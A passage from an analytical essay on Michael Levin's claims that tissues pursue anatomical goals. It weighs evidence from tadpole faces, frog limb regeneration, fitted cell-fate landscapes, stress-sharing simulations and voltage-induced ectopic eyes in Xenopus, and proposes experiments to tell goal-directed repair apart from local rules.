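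That cannot be the whole explanation. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025) compared tadpoles given thioridazine with tadpoles given ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. At stage 45, both groups had similar errors in the angle of the ceratohyal, a cartilage in the floor of the mouth. By stage 49, the angle was normal in the thioridazine group but worse in the ivermectin group. A cartilage of the lower jaw also got worse in every ivermectin tadpole, and their eyes, which had looked normal at first, became misshapen.

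Jones and colleagues point to several differences that might explain this. Thioridazine tadpoles had too many nerve branches in the head, and ivermectin tadpoles had too few. In the thioridazine group, the gene for the hormone prolactin was also more active, as was *mmp1*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down the material between cells. (The paper gives the rise in *mmp1* as 17.4 on a log₂ scale, which would be about 170,000-fold, so the scale may be mislabelled.) Ivermectin can cause its defects even when given later in development, so it may affect a different population of cells.

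None of these is established as the cause. Pinet and colleagues found that *mmp1* and a related gene, *mmp13*, were also raised in the ICI 118,551 tadpoles, which did not recover, so activity in these genes is not sufficient for recovery. The nerves are a more promising lead, but ivermectin tadpoles regained some of their nerves by stage 49 and their faces did not improve. Jones and colleagues plan to alter nerve activity directly in tadpoles that normally recover. Until someone does, the evidence is a comparison of two drugs that differ in many ways, and each cartilage and eye measurement comes from a single replicate of 24 to 30 animals per group.

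On Levin's hypothesis, ivermectin might have changed the target itself, because the drug affects ion channels and so can alter membrane voltage. But disabling the hydrogen pump also altered voltage, and many of those faces recovered. One could test the idea by displacing the jaw of an ivermectin tadpole a second time. If the drug had reset the target, the jaw should return to the abnormal position it held before the second displacement, whichever way the experimenter moved it. If the drug had only damaged the repair machinery, the jaw should stay roughly where the experimenter left it.

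### Frog legs

Frogs lose the ability to regrow a leg as they mature. *Xenopus* tadpoles at about stages 52 to 54 completely regrow an amputated hind leg, according to *Cellular responses in the FGF10‐mediated improvement of hindlimb regenerative capacity*. At stage 56 they regrow fewer toes, and from about stage 58 they produce only a spike of cartilage with no toes or joints.

Several groups have induced older animals to regrow legs better than they otherwise would. A normal leg begins as a bud that flattens into a paddle, and the toes then separate within it. According to Levin, an induced leg can instead grow a central stalk with a toe at the end, and more toes emerge from the sides. If it finishes as a normal leg, it is a good example of reaching the same anatomy by different means.

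The evidence that regrowth ends in normal anatomy is weaker. Murugan and colleagues (2022) enclosed the stumps of adult frogs in a small chamber containing five drugs for 24 hours, then watched the legs grow for 18 months. The frogs regained long, usable limbs, but their toes had no bone. *hoxc12/c13 as key regulators for rebooting the developmental program* describes young frogs in which researchers switched on two extra genes after amputation. The stump formed a bulge wider than the usual spike. As long as the researchers kept the genes active, for several weeks in some cases, the bulge stayed wide and hardly lengthened. These legs took an abnormal route and, at least while the treatment lasted, did not return to a normal form.

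An experimenter can induce regrowth without directing the muscle, nerve and skin separately. *Mechanisms of urodele limb regeneration* describes a drug mixture that changes the flow of hydrogen and sodium ions and triggers regrowth of a whole tail in tadpoles at a stage when they normally cannot regrow one. But getting a complicated result from a simple trigger is equally consistent with the tissue running a subroutine and with it pursuing a goal.

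The frog's spike also shows a problem with defining a target morphology by where growth stops. Growth in an untreated adult stops at a spike, so by this definition the spike is the frog's target, and the frog reaches it every time. Saying that the frog failed to regrow its leg requires evidence, other than where growth stops, that a leg is still the tissues' target.

### From the same end to a goal

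The inference from these experiments to a goal in the tissue has several steps.

1. Disturbed bodies end up with the same anatomy as undisturbed ones.
2. They reach it by different routes.
3. The route changes because of the disturbance, in a way that cancels its effect.
4. Anything that cancels disturbances in this way is comparing its present state with a stored target.
5. The tissue as a whole makes the comparison, and not just each cell for itself.

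If all five are true, the tissue has a goal in the cybernetic sense.

The evidence that bodies reach the same anatomy is strong for twins and for the newt's duct, partial for tadpole faces and doubtful for adult frog legs. The claim that they can reach it by different routes is well supported in newts and tadpoles. Reasonable evidence also suggests that the route changes in response to the disturbance, since larger cells stretch further round the duct and displaced jaws move in directions that normal jaws do not.

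The inference that the tadpole stores a target is much weaker. A ball released on an unusual side of a bowl takes an unusual path to the bottom without storing anything, and the same may be true of a displaced jaw. The jaw's unusual route shows that its movement depends on where it is, but not that anything in the tadpole represents where it should be.

The comparison with a setpoint does not have to happen at the level of the whole tissue, either. Each cell in a growing sheet might regulate only its own crowding, dividing when it has room and stopping when it does not. The sheet would then heal a hole of any shape, even though each setpoint applied only to a single cell.

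### Local rules without a stored target

Held gives the simplest rival explanation of the newt's duct, drawing on the embryologist Lewis Wolpert's theory of pattern formation. A morphogen is a signalling molecule that spreads through tissue from a source, and cells act according to how much of it reaches them. Suppose its concentration at the source is *C*₀, and that it diffuses at rate *D* and breaks down at rate *k*. At a distance *x* from the source, the concentration settles at

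C(x) = C₀ e^(−x/λ), where λ = √(D/k).

If cells join a structure only where the concentration exceeds a threshold *T*, the structure ends at

x* = λ ln(C₀/T).

With λ at 50 micrometres and *C*₀ eight times the threshold, the edge lies about 104 micrometres from the source. The formula does not include cell size, so if larger cells do not change how the morphogen spreads, ten small cells or five large ones will fill the same distance.

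Held's own work on fruit flies provides a contrast. The bristles on a fly's leg stand in rows, roughly five cells apart. In flies with three sets of chromosomes, the gaps widen in direct proportion to the diameter of the cells, and each row has fewer bristles. When cells grow, a rule based on the number of cells changes the anatomy, while a rule based on distance preserves it. The newt's constant duct may therefore show only that its cells follow a rule based on distance.

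Driesch's larvae are harder to explain like this. In an embryo half as long, the edge would still lie 104 micrometres from the source, and the larva would have the wrong proportions. A small change to the rule solves the problem. Suppose one end of the embryo produces the morphogen and the other end destroys it, with no breakdown in between. In an embryo of length *L* the concentration then falls in a straight line:

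C(x) = C₀(1 − x/L), so x* = L(1 − T/C₀).

If the threshold is half of *C*₀, the edge falls halfway along the embryo, whatever its length. Correct proportions therefore do not require a stored picture of the larva. The half-embryo must first re-establish a producing end and a destroying end, which takes further rules, but those could be local too.

This rival account is closer to the goal account than it sounds. A cell that compares a concentration with a threshold is comparing a measurement with a stored value, and if it also acts to correct the difference, it has a small goal of its own. But on the rival account, nothing stores the anatomy of the whole. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin propose an intermediate account, in which facial organs gauge their positions relative to nearby organs. Held thinks that Levin explains the newt's adaptability by a primitive form of consciousness, although the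 passage Held quotes uses the term "basal cognition".

### Telling the two apart

Both accounts predict recovery, so more examples of it will not show which is correct. Better experiments would test cases where the accounts predict different anatomies.

One could test this by moving a tadpole's eye and holding it in the new place. If the nearby nostril settles at its usual distance from the eye, it is following a local rule. If it settles in its usual place in the head, the rule must draw on information from further away. That would favour a larger target, though a gradient running the length of the head could produce the same result.

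One could also put a barrier in the jaw's way, as in James's example of Romeo and the wall. A jaw that simply slides towards an equilibrium should press against the barrier and stop. If the jaw instead moved further from its normal position at first to get round the barrier, that would be much better evidence of a goal, particularly if it got round barriers of several shapes.

The most direct experiment would change the supposed target and leave the rest of the machinery alone. An experimenter would identify the physical state thought to store the anatomy, alter it briefly, check that the cells had otherwise returned to normal, and then injure the animal in several different ways. Repair should produce the new anatomy after every injury if a stored target guides it, or restore the old one if it follows unchanged local rules.

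Flatworms are the closest existing case, because a brief treatment can change the shape they regenerate into. Someone who thinks local rules explain regeneration can still reply that the treatment switched a network of cells from one stable state to another. That reply would be much harder to defend if researchers could introduce a pattern that the species never normally produces, predict the resulting anatomy from the pattern alone, and confirm that injured animals rebuild it.

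## Steering parts by changing what is easy for them

The cells of a limb may share a target anatomy, but no single cell can sense the whole limb and work out what the limb needs. On Levin's view, the cell does not have to, because the limb as a whole changes which states are easy for the cell to reach. Someone watching only that cell would see it settle into the easiest state nearby, as ordinary physics predicts, with no sign of a larger goal.

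### A ball on a changing landscape

In 1957 Conrad Waddington drew a developing cell as a ball rolling down through branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* (Sáez, Briscoe and Rand, 2022) explains how to turn this picture into equations. The ball's position represents the cell's state, such as the activity of its genes. The low points are states in which the cell can rest, and signals from outside the cell change the shape of the ground.

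Let *x* be the state of a part and V(x; h) the height of the landscape at *x*. The part moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope:

dx/dt = −∂V/∂x.

The higher level sets *h*, which changes the shape of the landscape, but it never sets *x*. To deform the option space is to change *h*. A simple example is

V(x; h) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx.

When *h* is zero, this landscape has two hollows, at −1 and +1, separated by a ridge 0.25 high. A part settles in the hollow on the side of the ridge where it starts. Raising *h* tilts the landscape down towards the right. At *h* = 0.2, the left hollow has moved only slightly, to −0.88, but the ridge is now only 0.08 above it.

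If *h* keeps rising, the left hollow and the ridge eventually meet and vanish. The slope is zero at both, so x³ − x = h. They meet where the curvature is also zero, so 3x² = 1 and x = −1/√3. Substituting this into the first equation gives h = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value every part ends up on the right, although the higher level has not sent directions to any of them. Mathematicians call this merger a fold bifurcation. According to Sáez and colleagues, it is the only way a resting state typically disappears when a signal changes gradually.

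Smaller changes in *h* matter too, because random fluctuations sometimes carry a cell over a ridge. The average wait for a crossing grows roughly as e^(B/D), where *B* is the height of the ridge and *D* is the strength of the fluctuations. If *D* is 0.02, raising *h* from 0 to 0.2 shortens the wait several thousandfold, even though both hollows remain.

The change in *h* need not be permanent. With *h* at 0.5, a part that starts at −1 takes about five units of time to reach the midpoint. If *h* goes back to zero after that, the part continues to +1 and stays there. If *h* goes back to zero sooner, the part returns to −1.

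In the special case of Powers's soldier, whose arm follows a helicopter, the landscape has a single hollow, and the higher loop only moves it. A higher level can also change a part's options without moving any hollow. Halving every height in the example at *h* = 0 leaves the hollows at −1 and +1 but makes the ridge between them half as high.

When a state has two or more dimensions, the heights alone do not determine where a part goes. Sáez and colleagues use the more general equation

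dx/dt = −G⁻¹∇V,

where ∇V is the direction of steepest ascent and *G* is a matrix that can turn the part's path away from the steepest way down. They show two systems with identical heights in which cells leaving the same hollow end up in different places, because *G* differs. A signal could therefore redirect cells without raising or lowering any part of the landscape.

### One signal for a thousand cells

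Suppose, to illustrate with made-up numbers, that a tissue has 1,000 cells and all of them need to move from the left hollow to the right one. A controller that dictated 100 steps to each cell, at eight bits per step, would have to send 800,000 bits. It would also have to keep measuring every cell, because a disturbance could make the remaining instructions wrong. Sending one shared value of *h* to all the cells, at the same precision, would take eight bits.

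The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of deformation, because much of the saving comes from sending every cell the same message and leaving the details to the cell. A broadcast command to "go right" would take only one bit, provided the cells could carry it out. But with a sustained *h*, a cell knocked back to the left returns to the right without another message.

If identical cells all start in the same place, a shared signal cannot send 500 of them to each side. For that, the cells have to differ or the signal has to vary across the tissue. A morphogen gradient varies in this way, and it can be described with only two numbers, the concentration at the source and the distance over which it fades. The signal also doesn't contain all the information needed to build anything. The shape of the landscape depends on the cell's genes and history, and *h* only alters that existing landscape.

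### Landscapes fitted to real cells

Biologists can now fit such landscapes to data. *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models* describes the state of a cell in a small roundworm as moving downhill on a surface whose shape depends on the signals the cell receives. The definition above has the same structure.

In *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*, Fontaine, Delás and colleagues (2026) studied the cells that build the spinal cord. In an embryo, a protein called Sonic Hedgehog spreads from one side of the future cord, and cells become different types depending on how much reaches them and for how long. Fontaine and colleagues grew mouse stem cells in dishes and gave them four concentrations of a drug that activates the same signalling pathway.

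Without the drug, most cells settled in an early state, p0/p1. At 10 nanomolar, some moved on to p2 and then to pMN, the state that produces motor neurons. The p2 state was only weakly stable, and cells left it gradually. At 500 nanomolar it was no longer stable, and cells reached pMN faster. A separate route to another cell type, p3, opened only at the two highest concentrations. The signal therefore changed both which states cells could reach and how stable those states were.

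The fitted model then correctly predicted how cells would respond to patterns of signal change over time that the researchers had not used to build the model. It also predicted the proportions of cell types in laboratory-grown human tissue, which develops on a different timetable. This is good evidence that an outside signal can steer cells by changing their options. It is weaker evidence about goals above the level of the cell, because the experimenters chose the signal's concentration and the tissue could not adjust it.

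The cells did not all respond alike. Fontaine and colleagues infer that cells in the same state have slightly different landscapes, so the same concentration can send them down different routes. A whole that steers its parts with a shared signal may have to tolerate some parts going the wrong way, or correct them by other means.

### Other ways to control a part

Many kinds of control could move the cells in the example from −1 to +1. The easiest way to tell them apart is to push a cell back to the left afterwards and watch what happens.

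| Kind of control | What the controller does | If a cell is knocked back |
|---|---|---|
| Deformation | Holds *h* at 0.5 | It returns by itself |
| Direct command | Places each cell at +1 | It stays on the left until the controller moves it again |
| Hard constraint | Puts a wall at zero behind the cells | The wall stops it from crossing |
| Trigger | Gives each cell one push that starts a fixed routine | It stays on the left unless something triggers the routine again |
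| Incentive for a planner | Offers a reward for being at +1 | It returns if it still expects the reward to be worth the effort |
| Selection among parts | Removes the cells on the left | The controller removes it too |

Some of these overlap. A wall is an infinitely steep slope. A temporary change in *h* is hard to distinguish from a trigger once it is over, because the landscape is back to normal and a displaced cell will stay where it is put. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to disturb the cell while the signal is present.

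An incentive differs from deformation because a planner can think about the offer. Unlike a cell that simply moves downhill, a planner can hold out for a larger reward or find a way to collect the reward without doing the work. Collecting rewards without doing the work is a familiar problem in designing rewards for machine learning.

Selection can change a population's average even when no individual cell changes. If half the cells start at −1 and half at +1, removing the first half shifts the average from 0 to +1. The best way to distinguish selection from change within cells is to follow individual cells. Fontaine and colleagues instead measured different cells at successive times, but they found many with patterns of gene activity partway between two resting states, which selection among cells already in those resting states would not produce.

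A higher level might also choose among the goals its parts already have. *Goal Assembly as a Formalism of Evolvable Design* (Czégel, 2025) builds larger goals out of smaller ones in this way. Two parts with two goal states each have four joint states, and the pair might keep two of these as its own goals. Pairs then combine into fours in the same way, fours into eights, and so on. After ten steps, 1,024 parts have 2^1024 possible combinations of goal states, but the top level still chooses between two. Czégel allows interactions to alter the parts' goals, so the proposal does not rule out deformation. The distinctive evidence for deformation would be a part that, inside the whole, rests in a state it never occupies alone.

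### McShea's upper direction

Levin says his view is closely aligned with the biologist Daniel McShea's idea of upper direction. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argued that everything that seems goal-directed, from thermostats to developing embryos, is organised in the same way, with a smaller thing moving within a larger structure that directs it in a general way without determining exactly what it does.

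*Agency as Internal Control*, by Babcock and McShea, gives the example of dung beetles. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung needs to get away from the pile before another beetle steals the ball. It keeps to a straight line over stones and through grass by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. Their brains and legs still worked, but they had lost their only source of information about which way to go.

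Babcock and McShea make the same argument about embryos. A cell's genes contain no information about where the cell is in the body, so guidance has to come from something larger, such as a chemical gradient that covers many cells. If a cell strays, the gradient can bring it back because it is present wherever the cell has gone.

Upper direction is broader than deformation in one respect, because the larger structure only has to supply a slope. The sky, for example, guides the beetle without changing in response to it. In Levin's proposal, the whole changes the slope to suit its own goal. Babcock and McShea do not require the larger structure to have a goal, and they stress that the sky has no intentions.

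Their definition of control is useful for both ideas. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who drew it from the psychologist B. F. Skinner: A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Someone who throws a pair of dice causes the result but does not control it. By this standard, a whole's control over its parts can vary greatly with circumstances. In the worked example without noise, raising *h* from 0 to 0.3 hardly moves a part in the left hollow, but raising it further to 0.4 sends the part to the other side.

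### Stress signals

A body has no operator to set *h*, so something in the tissue must set it. Levin's main candidate is stress, by which he means a signal that grows stronger the further a cell or tissue is from its setpoint.

A developing organ may be in the wrong place, with other cells blocking its way. Those cells are already at their own setpoints, so nothing prompts them to move. But if the misplaced tissue leaks stress molecules, its neighbours absorb them. Cells throughout the body use the same molecules, so a neighbour cannot tell the leaked molecules from its own. It becomes more ready to move, and its stress falls once the organ has passed. The neighbours therefore help the organ while each responds only to its own stress level.

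Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, write that leaked stress bends the landscape for neighbouring cells and also raises their "temperature", meaning how much they explore at random. Bending the landscape makes one side of the ridge more attractive, while extra random movement makes the ridge easier to cross in either direction. Because the waiting time depends on B/D, doubling the fluctuations has about the same effect as halving the ridge. This makes new states easier to reach but gives the neighbours no direction. They could still find a direction by trial and error if they moved less as the stress faded, much as *E. coli* tumbles less when food becomes more concentrated.

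Shreesha and Levin tested stress sharing in a simulation. They scrambled a picture of a smiling face on a grid of 30 by 30 black and white cells, and counted a cell as stressed if its colour was wrong for its position. They compared three populations. In the first two, stressed cells could move by swapping places with other cells, but could not displace correct ones. In the first, however, stressed cells could share their stress with the correct cells in their way, which then let them through. In the third, no cell could move. The researchers bred each population for 1,000 generations, each time keeping the starting patterns that produced the best faces.

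The population with stress sharing completed the face by about generation 400. After 1,000 generations, the population without movement reached a score of 0.975 out of 1, and the one with movement but no sharing reached only 0.91. Limited movement seems to have been worse than none because it improved the faces quickly at first, which reduced the pressure on the starting patterns to improve. The advantage of sharing depended on the size of the task. On a 50 by 50 grid, no population finished within 1,000 generations, and the one with sharing did no better than the one without movement.

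The simulation shows that it helps if misplaced cells can get past correct ones, but not that stress would make the correct cells let them through, because Shreesha and Levin programmed that response. When a correct cell receives the signal, it opens a temporary tunnel and keeps its place. It doesn't become more mobile, explore or move toward an easier state, so the signal is a trigger in the table's terms.

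Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, left more to evolution. Their simulated cells could pass each other a "stress" molecule that had no built-in effect on a cell's state. A small neural network in each cell determined how much to send and how to respond, and these networks evolved as the researchers selected tissues that formed three coloured stripes. The successful tissues came to use the molecule, which is better evidence that such a signal is useful. However, every cell also had some information about the larger target from the start, because it received a measure of how far its own patch was from the size of a full stripe.

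Shreesha and Levin say the molecules that would carry such a signal in living tissue are still largely unknown. If researchers identified one, they could block its release from a tadpole's displaced jaw. The hypothesis predicts that the surrounding tissue would then give way less easily, even if the jaw's own cells were healthy and still moving.

### The locked refrigerator

Levin also applies the idea to a person who wants to eat less at night. Before bed, the person locks the refrigerator and puts the key somewhere inconvenient. At midnight, the person is hungry and cares less about long-term health, but is too lazy to look for the key. The lock makes eating more trouble than it is worth without changing the midnight self's hunger or values.

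Hiding the key is a deformation because it only makes the refrigerator harder to open. The midnight self can still get in if the need is great enough, for instance if the refrigerator contains medicine. If the person threw the key into a river and the lock could not be broken, that would be a hard constraint.

The refrigerator example fits other parts of the theory less well. A person can plan around the lock, perhaps by ordering a pizza or hiding biscuits the evening before, so the lock works partly like an incentive. Levin counts past and future selves among the overlapping agents that make up a person, but the evening self does not contain the midnight self as a tissue contains a cell. This is therefore not a case of upper direction. The example shows how one agent can steer another by changing its options, but not whether bodies steer their cells this way.

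### Measuring how far a whole steers its parts

Levin proposes that a whole is integrated to the extent that it distorts its parts' options in ways that bring the whole closer to its goal. On this view, a heap of sand has almost no integration and a body has a great deal. The proposal is attractive because it turns the vague question of whether something is really one thing into a question that might have a numerical answer.

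We can estimate a whole's influence on a part by comparing the part inside the whole with the same part alone, but being alone is not a neutral setting that corresponds to *h* = 0. If isolated cells end up on the left and right equally often, but cells inside the tissue always end up on the right, the tissue's influence amounts to one bit per cell. McMillen and Levin treat skin cells that crawl towards one electrode, while their fragments crawl towards the other, as a small case of a whole bending the landscape for its components. But cutting a fragment from a cell may change the fragment itself, and even a whole cell in a dish has its options affected by the nutrient fluid around it.

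A second problem is that more distortion is not always better. A controller that dictated every step would distort its parts' options completely, and would therefore score as the most integrated whole. Yet Levin's theory is about wholes that leave their parts room to solve problems. He points out that competent parts can often do their local job even when the whole has shaped their options imperfectly. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that goal-directed behaviour arises when a part is partly free and partly directed, in a delicate balance. If that is right, a good measure must also record how much the parts can still do for themselves.

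It may be better to disturb the whole than to isolate its parts. Suppose a tissue regulates a quantity *q*, which is the average state of its cells plus some outside disturbance *d*. Let its target be *M*, and let it set the cells' landscape according to its error:

h = k(M − q),

where *k* is how strongly the tissue responds. If each cell has a single hollow at *x* = *h*, then *q* settles at

q = (kM + d)/(1 + k).

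A disturbance of size *d* therefore shifts *q* by only d/(1 + k). When *k* is 9, the cells cancel nine tenths of the disturbance. When an experimenter blocks the signal, *k* is zero and the whole disturbance remains. The difference between the shifts with and without the signal measures how much of the disturbance the whole cancels by steering its parts.

This measure doesn't count distortions that don't benefit the whole, such as those a tumour causes in surrounding tissue. It is hard to apply in practice because a drug that blocks the signal may also harm the cells. It also can't identify the goal, so the experimenter has to specify it first, as with Chis-Ciure and Levin's K.

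### Does the idea exclude anything?

Every outside influence makes some states easier to reach and others harder. Drought and poison both change the options of the cells in a leaf. If all such influences count as deforming the option space, then the claim that wholes steer their parts in this way is true but almost uninformative.

The mathematics strengthens this objection. Sáez and colleagues point out that, in the broad class of systems they consider, any system that always settles to rest has a height function that decreases along every path. One can therefore draw a landscape before and after almost any influence. Even micromanagement fits, since a controller could give each cell its own steep valley and move the bottom at every step. The picture does exclude cells that repeat a cycle, such as those that time the formation of an embryo's body segments, because nothing can keep rolling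 downhill and return to the same place. This exception doesn't answer the objection, since outside signals can influence cycling cells too.

Upper direction has a similar problem. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum coming to rest, and a good theory of goals should distinguish them. Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, and they credit a hurricane with a little agency because its rotating winds shape the eye inside it. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, does argue that some evolutionary trends fall outside their theory. But if a falling rock counts as goal-directed, upper direction alone can't show that a body is special.

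Fields and Levin judge any statement about goals by how much prediction and control it provides. A landscape drawn afterward to fit whatever happened provides neither. The landscape that Fontaine and colleagues fitted could have failed, because it made predictions about signals they had not yet tried.

Three conditions would give the idea of steering by deformation some real content:

1. A few shared signals must predict what many parts do, including at signal levels that nobody has tested before.
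2. The parts must correct small disturbances by themselves while the signals stay fixed.
3. The signals must depend on how far the whole is from its goal, and must change in a way that reduces the distance.

Micromanagement fails the first condition because it needs separate instructions for each part. Drought and the rock in the well fail the third because the weather does not respond to the state of the leaf, nor gravity to the progress of the rock. A heated room with a thermostat passes the third, but its parts are air molecules, which have no goals of their own. Levin's proposal already includes the third condition when it refers to a higher-level goal, and his objection to micromanagement implies the other two. Meeting these conditions does not settle whether *h* is a cause in its own right or only a summary of what the parts are doing to one another.

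The spinal cord cells largely meet the first two conditions. The third remains open because the experimenters set the level of the drug. One could test that condition in an embryo by removing some of the cells that would become motor neurons. If the tissue steers its cells towards a goal, the Sonic Hedgehog signal reaching the remaining cells, or some other signal, should change in a way that replaces the missing ones.

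## Growing an eye in the wrong place with a voltage signal

Levin proposes that membrane voltage, like stress, might steer cells during growth. Some of the most striking evidence comes from frog embryos that grew eyes on their guts and tails after researchers altered the voltage of their cells.

Pai, Aw and colleagues (2012), in *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*, first examined normal embryos with a voltage-sensitive dye. They found two small patches of cells with an unusual voltage, one on each side of the region that becomes the front of the brain. Electrode recordings showed that these cells were about 10 millivolts more negative than their neighbours. The researchers then used light to turn a fluorescent protein in the patches from green to red, and later found red cells in the lens and retina, which showed that the patches contained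 future eye cells.

The voltage pattern appeared before the activity of two eye genes, *Pax6* and *Rx1*, separated into a left and a right region. This order fits the idea that voltage helps place the eyes, but it doesn't show that the eyes need the pattern.

### Disturbing the normal pattern

In a four-cell frog embryo, the two cells on the dorsal (back) side give rise to the eyes. Pai and colleagues injected these two cells with messenger RNA, the molecule from which cells make proteins, for one of two ion channels. EXP1 depolarises the cell by letting positive ions in, while GlyR depolarises it by letting chloride out when the drug ivermectin holds the channel open. Eyes were malformed in 46% of the EXP1 tadpoles and 48% of the GlyR tadpoles. Injecting the other two cells had no significant effect on the eyes. When the researchers treated only one side of an embryo, only that side had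 a defective eye.

GlyR also allowed them to vary the strength of the disturbance. An open channel pulls a cell towards the voltage at which the flow of its ion balances out, which the Nernst equation gives as

E = (RT/zF) ln(c_out/c_in).

Here *z* is the ion's charge, *c_out* and *c_in* are its concentrations outside and inside the cell, and RT/F is about 25 millivolts at the embryos' temperature. Chloride has a charge of −1, so with 10.5 millimolar outside and 60 inside, *E* is about +44 millivolts. Raising the outside concentration to 60 brings *E* down to zero, so the channel depolarises the cell less. The share of tadpoles with malformed eyes fell from 48% to 21%.

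Pai and colleagues expected depolarisation to stop once the concentrations were equal. But the cells normally rest tens of millivolts below zero, so a channel pulling them towards zero should still have depolarised them somewhat. That may be one reason the rescue was incomplete.

In about half of the embryos examined, depolarisation also shrank or distorted the regions where *Pax6* and *Rx1* were active. Interfering with the Pax6 protein, in turn, disrupted the voltage pattern in 19 of 25 embryos. Voltage and *Pax6* therefore seem to sustain each other, so it would be misleading to call either one the sole starting point of an eye.

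### Eyes on the gut and tail

Pai and colleagues next tested whether a change in voltage could make an eye grow somewhere else. They injected all four cells of the embryo with RNA for a defective part of a potassium channel. The defective part stops the embryo's own channels of that type from working, which depolarises the cells. About 25% of the tadpoles had defects in their normal eyes, and about 20% had eye tissue in the wrong place, often just a patch of lens or of the pigmented layer behind the retina. Complete extra eyes, with lens, retina and pigmented layer, grew in 7.5%.

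Most of the extra tissue was in the head, but some was on the gut or in the tail. The complete eyes were cup-shaped, and their rods, cones and other retinal cells lay in much the same layers as in a normal eye. Pai and colleagues did not test whether the tadpoles could see with these eyes.

Genes can also start an eye. *Pax6 induces ectopic eyes in a vertebrate* (1999) describes frogs that grew extra eyes when cells made too much Pax6. According to Pai and colleagues, however, Pax6 alone can start an eye only in the front part of the future nervous system, where cells are already prepared to form one. A larger set of genes can start eyes elsewhere. *Programming Pluripotent Precursor Cells Derived from Xenopus Embryos* describes early frog cells that normally become skin when grafted onto an embryo's flank. When researchers gave these cells RNA for seven proteins that switch on eye development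 and then grafted them, the cells formed eyes, one close to the gut. The voltage treatment is simpler because it needs only one kind of RNA, but it is not the only way to grow an eye far from the head.

### Is the voltage itself responsible?

An ion channel might affect a cell in ways unrelated to voltage, for instance by binding to other proteins. Pai and colleagues therefore tried several other channels, which carry different ions, and most produced ectopic eyes. They also combined the defective potassium channel with Kv1.5, a working potassium channel that makes cells more negative. The share of tadpoles with ectopic eye tissue fell from 20% to 2%, and defects in the normal eyes fell from 25% to 11%.

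Kv1.5 also causes ectopic eyes on its own, which strengthens this evidence. In another experiment, 17 of 72 tadpoles injected with Kv1.5 had them. If both treatments worked by causing general damage to cells, giving them together should have produced more ectopic eyes. Instead, their effects largely cancelled out, as expected if the two channels pushed the voltage in opposite directions.

Both a depolarising channel and a hyperpolarising one (which makes cells more negative) can produce eyes. Pai and colleagues propose that this is because cells form eye tissue only within a narrow range of voltages. Cells that start above this range enter it when they become more negative, and cells that start below it enter it when they depolarise.

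To test this, they injected embryos with a sodium channel and kept them in four concentrations of sodium. If the concentration inside the cells is 20 millimolar, the Nernst equation gives these values:

| Sodium outside (millimolar) | Voltage towards which the channel pulls the cell | Ectopic eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −17 millivolts | No |
| 15 | −7 millivolts | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | No |
| 40 | +17 millivolts | No |

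The result supports a narrow range, although only one concentration worked. Pai and colleagues call that concentration a hyperpolarising condition, but it is hyperpolarising only relative to the two higher concentrations. A channel that pulls a cell's voltage towards −7 millivolts will depolarise a cell that normally rests at −20.

Later measurements by the same laboratory raise another difficulty. *Local and long-range endogenous resting potential gradients antagonistically regulate apoptosis and proliferation* (Pai, Lemire and colleagues, 2015) gives typical voltages of about −20 millivolts outside the future brain and −50 inside it. Future eye cells are more negative than their neighbours, so depolarising a typical cell outside the brain should move it further from the eye range. Some cells in the gut and tail, however, may start out much more negative than average. Measuring the same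 cells before and after treatment, and recording which ones form eyes, would test this.

To find out how a cell turns a change in voltage into a change in gene activity, Pai and colleagues added drugs to embryos injected with Kv1.5.

| Drug | What it blocks | Tadpoles with ectopic eye tissue |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 17 of 72 (23.6%) |
| Fluoxetine | Serotonin transport | 10 of 46 (21.7%) |
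| Lindane | Gap junctions | 13 of 46 (28.3%) |
| Verapamil | Voltage-sensitive calcium channels | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

They concluded that calcium entering through voltage-sensitive channels probably carries the signal, as it does in many cells. But verapamil also blocks human Kv1.5, as David Rampe and colleagues reported in 1993, so the drug may have prevented the eyes simply by disabling the channel meant to induce them. Repeating the test on eyes induced by the defective potassium channel would avoid this problem.

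Depolarisation does much more than start eye development. Pai, Martyniuk and colleagues (2015), in *Genome‐wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change*, depolarised frog embryos in two different ways and looked for genes that responded to both. At an early stage of development, 380 genes had become at least twice as active and 140 had become at most half as active. The affected genes included some involved in bone, brain and immune development. The effect of a particular voltage, including whether it starts an eye, must therefore depend on which cells have it and when.

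There is good evidence that voltage itself matters, mainly because channels for different ions had similar effects and opposing channels cancelled each other out. The evidence that eye formation depends on one precise voltage is weaker. Levin is an author of all three voltage studies, so replication by another laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

### Do treated cells recruit their neighbours?

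Levin also claims, in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, that if an experimenter treats too few cells to build an eye, the treated cells recruit untreated neighbours to help. This would be important evidence for a goal above the level of the cell, because the group would be correcting an error in the size of the organ, which no single cell has.

The evidence is a picture of a lens growing in the wrong place. In the version printed in Levin's TAME paper, cells with the added channel also carry a marker enzyme that stains them blue-green. Unstained brown cells form part of the same lens.

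The 2012 experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. Pai and colleagues injected the same kind of label along with the defective channel and reported that all of the ectopic eye tissue contained the label. They concluded that the treated cells had themselves become eye tissue.

The picture's source does not settle the matter. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* credits it to the TAME paper, which credits *The Zahn drawings* (Zahn, Levin and Adams, 2017). But that article presents 27 new illustrations of frog embryos and tadpoles, and its abstract mentions no experiment on lenses. The credit may be for a drawing used elsewhere in the figure. Neither caption gives the number of embryos treated, the number of cells injected, the frequency of recruitment or the share of the lens that was unstained.

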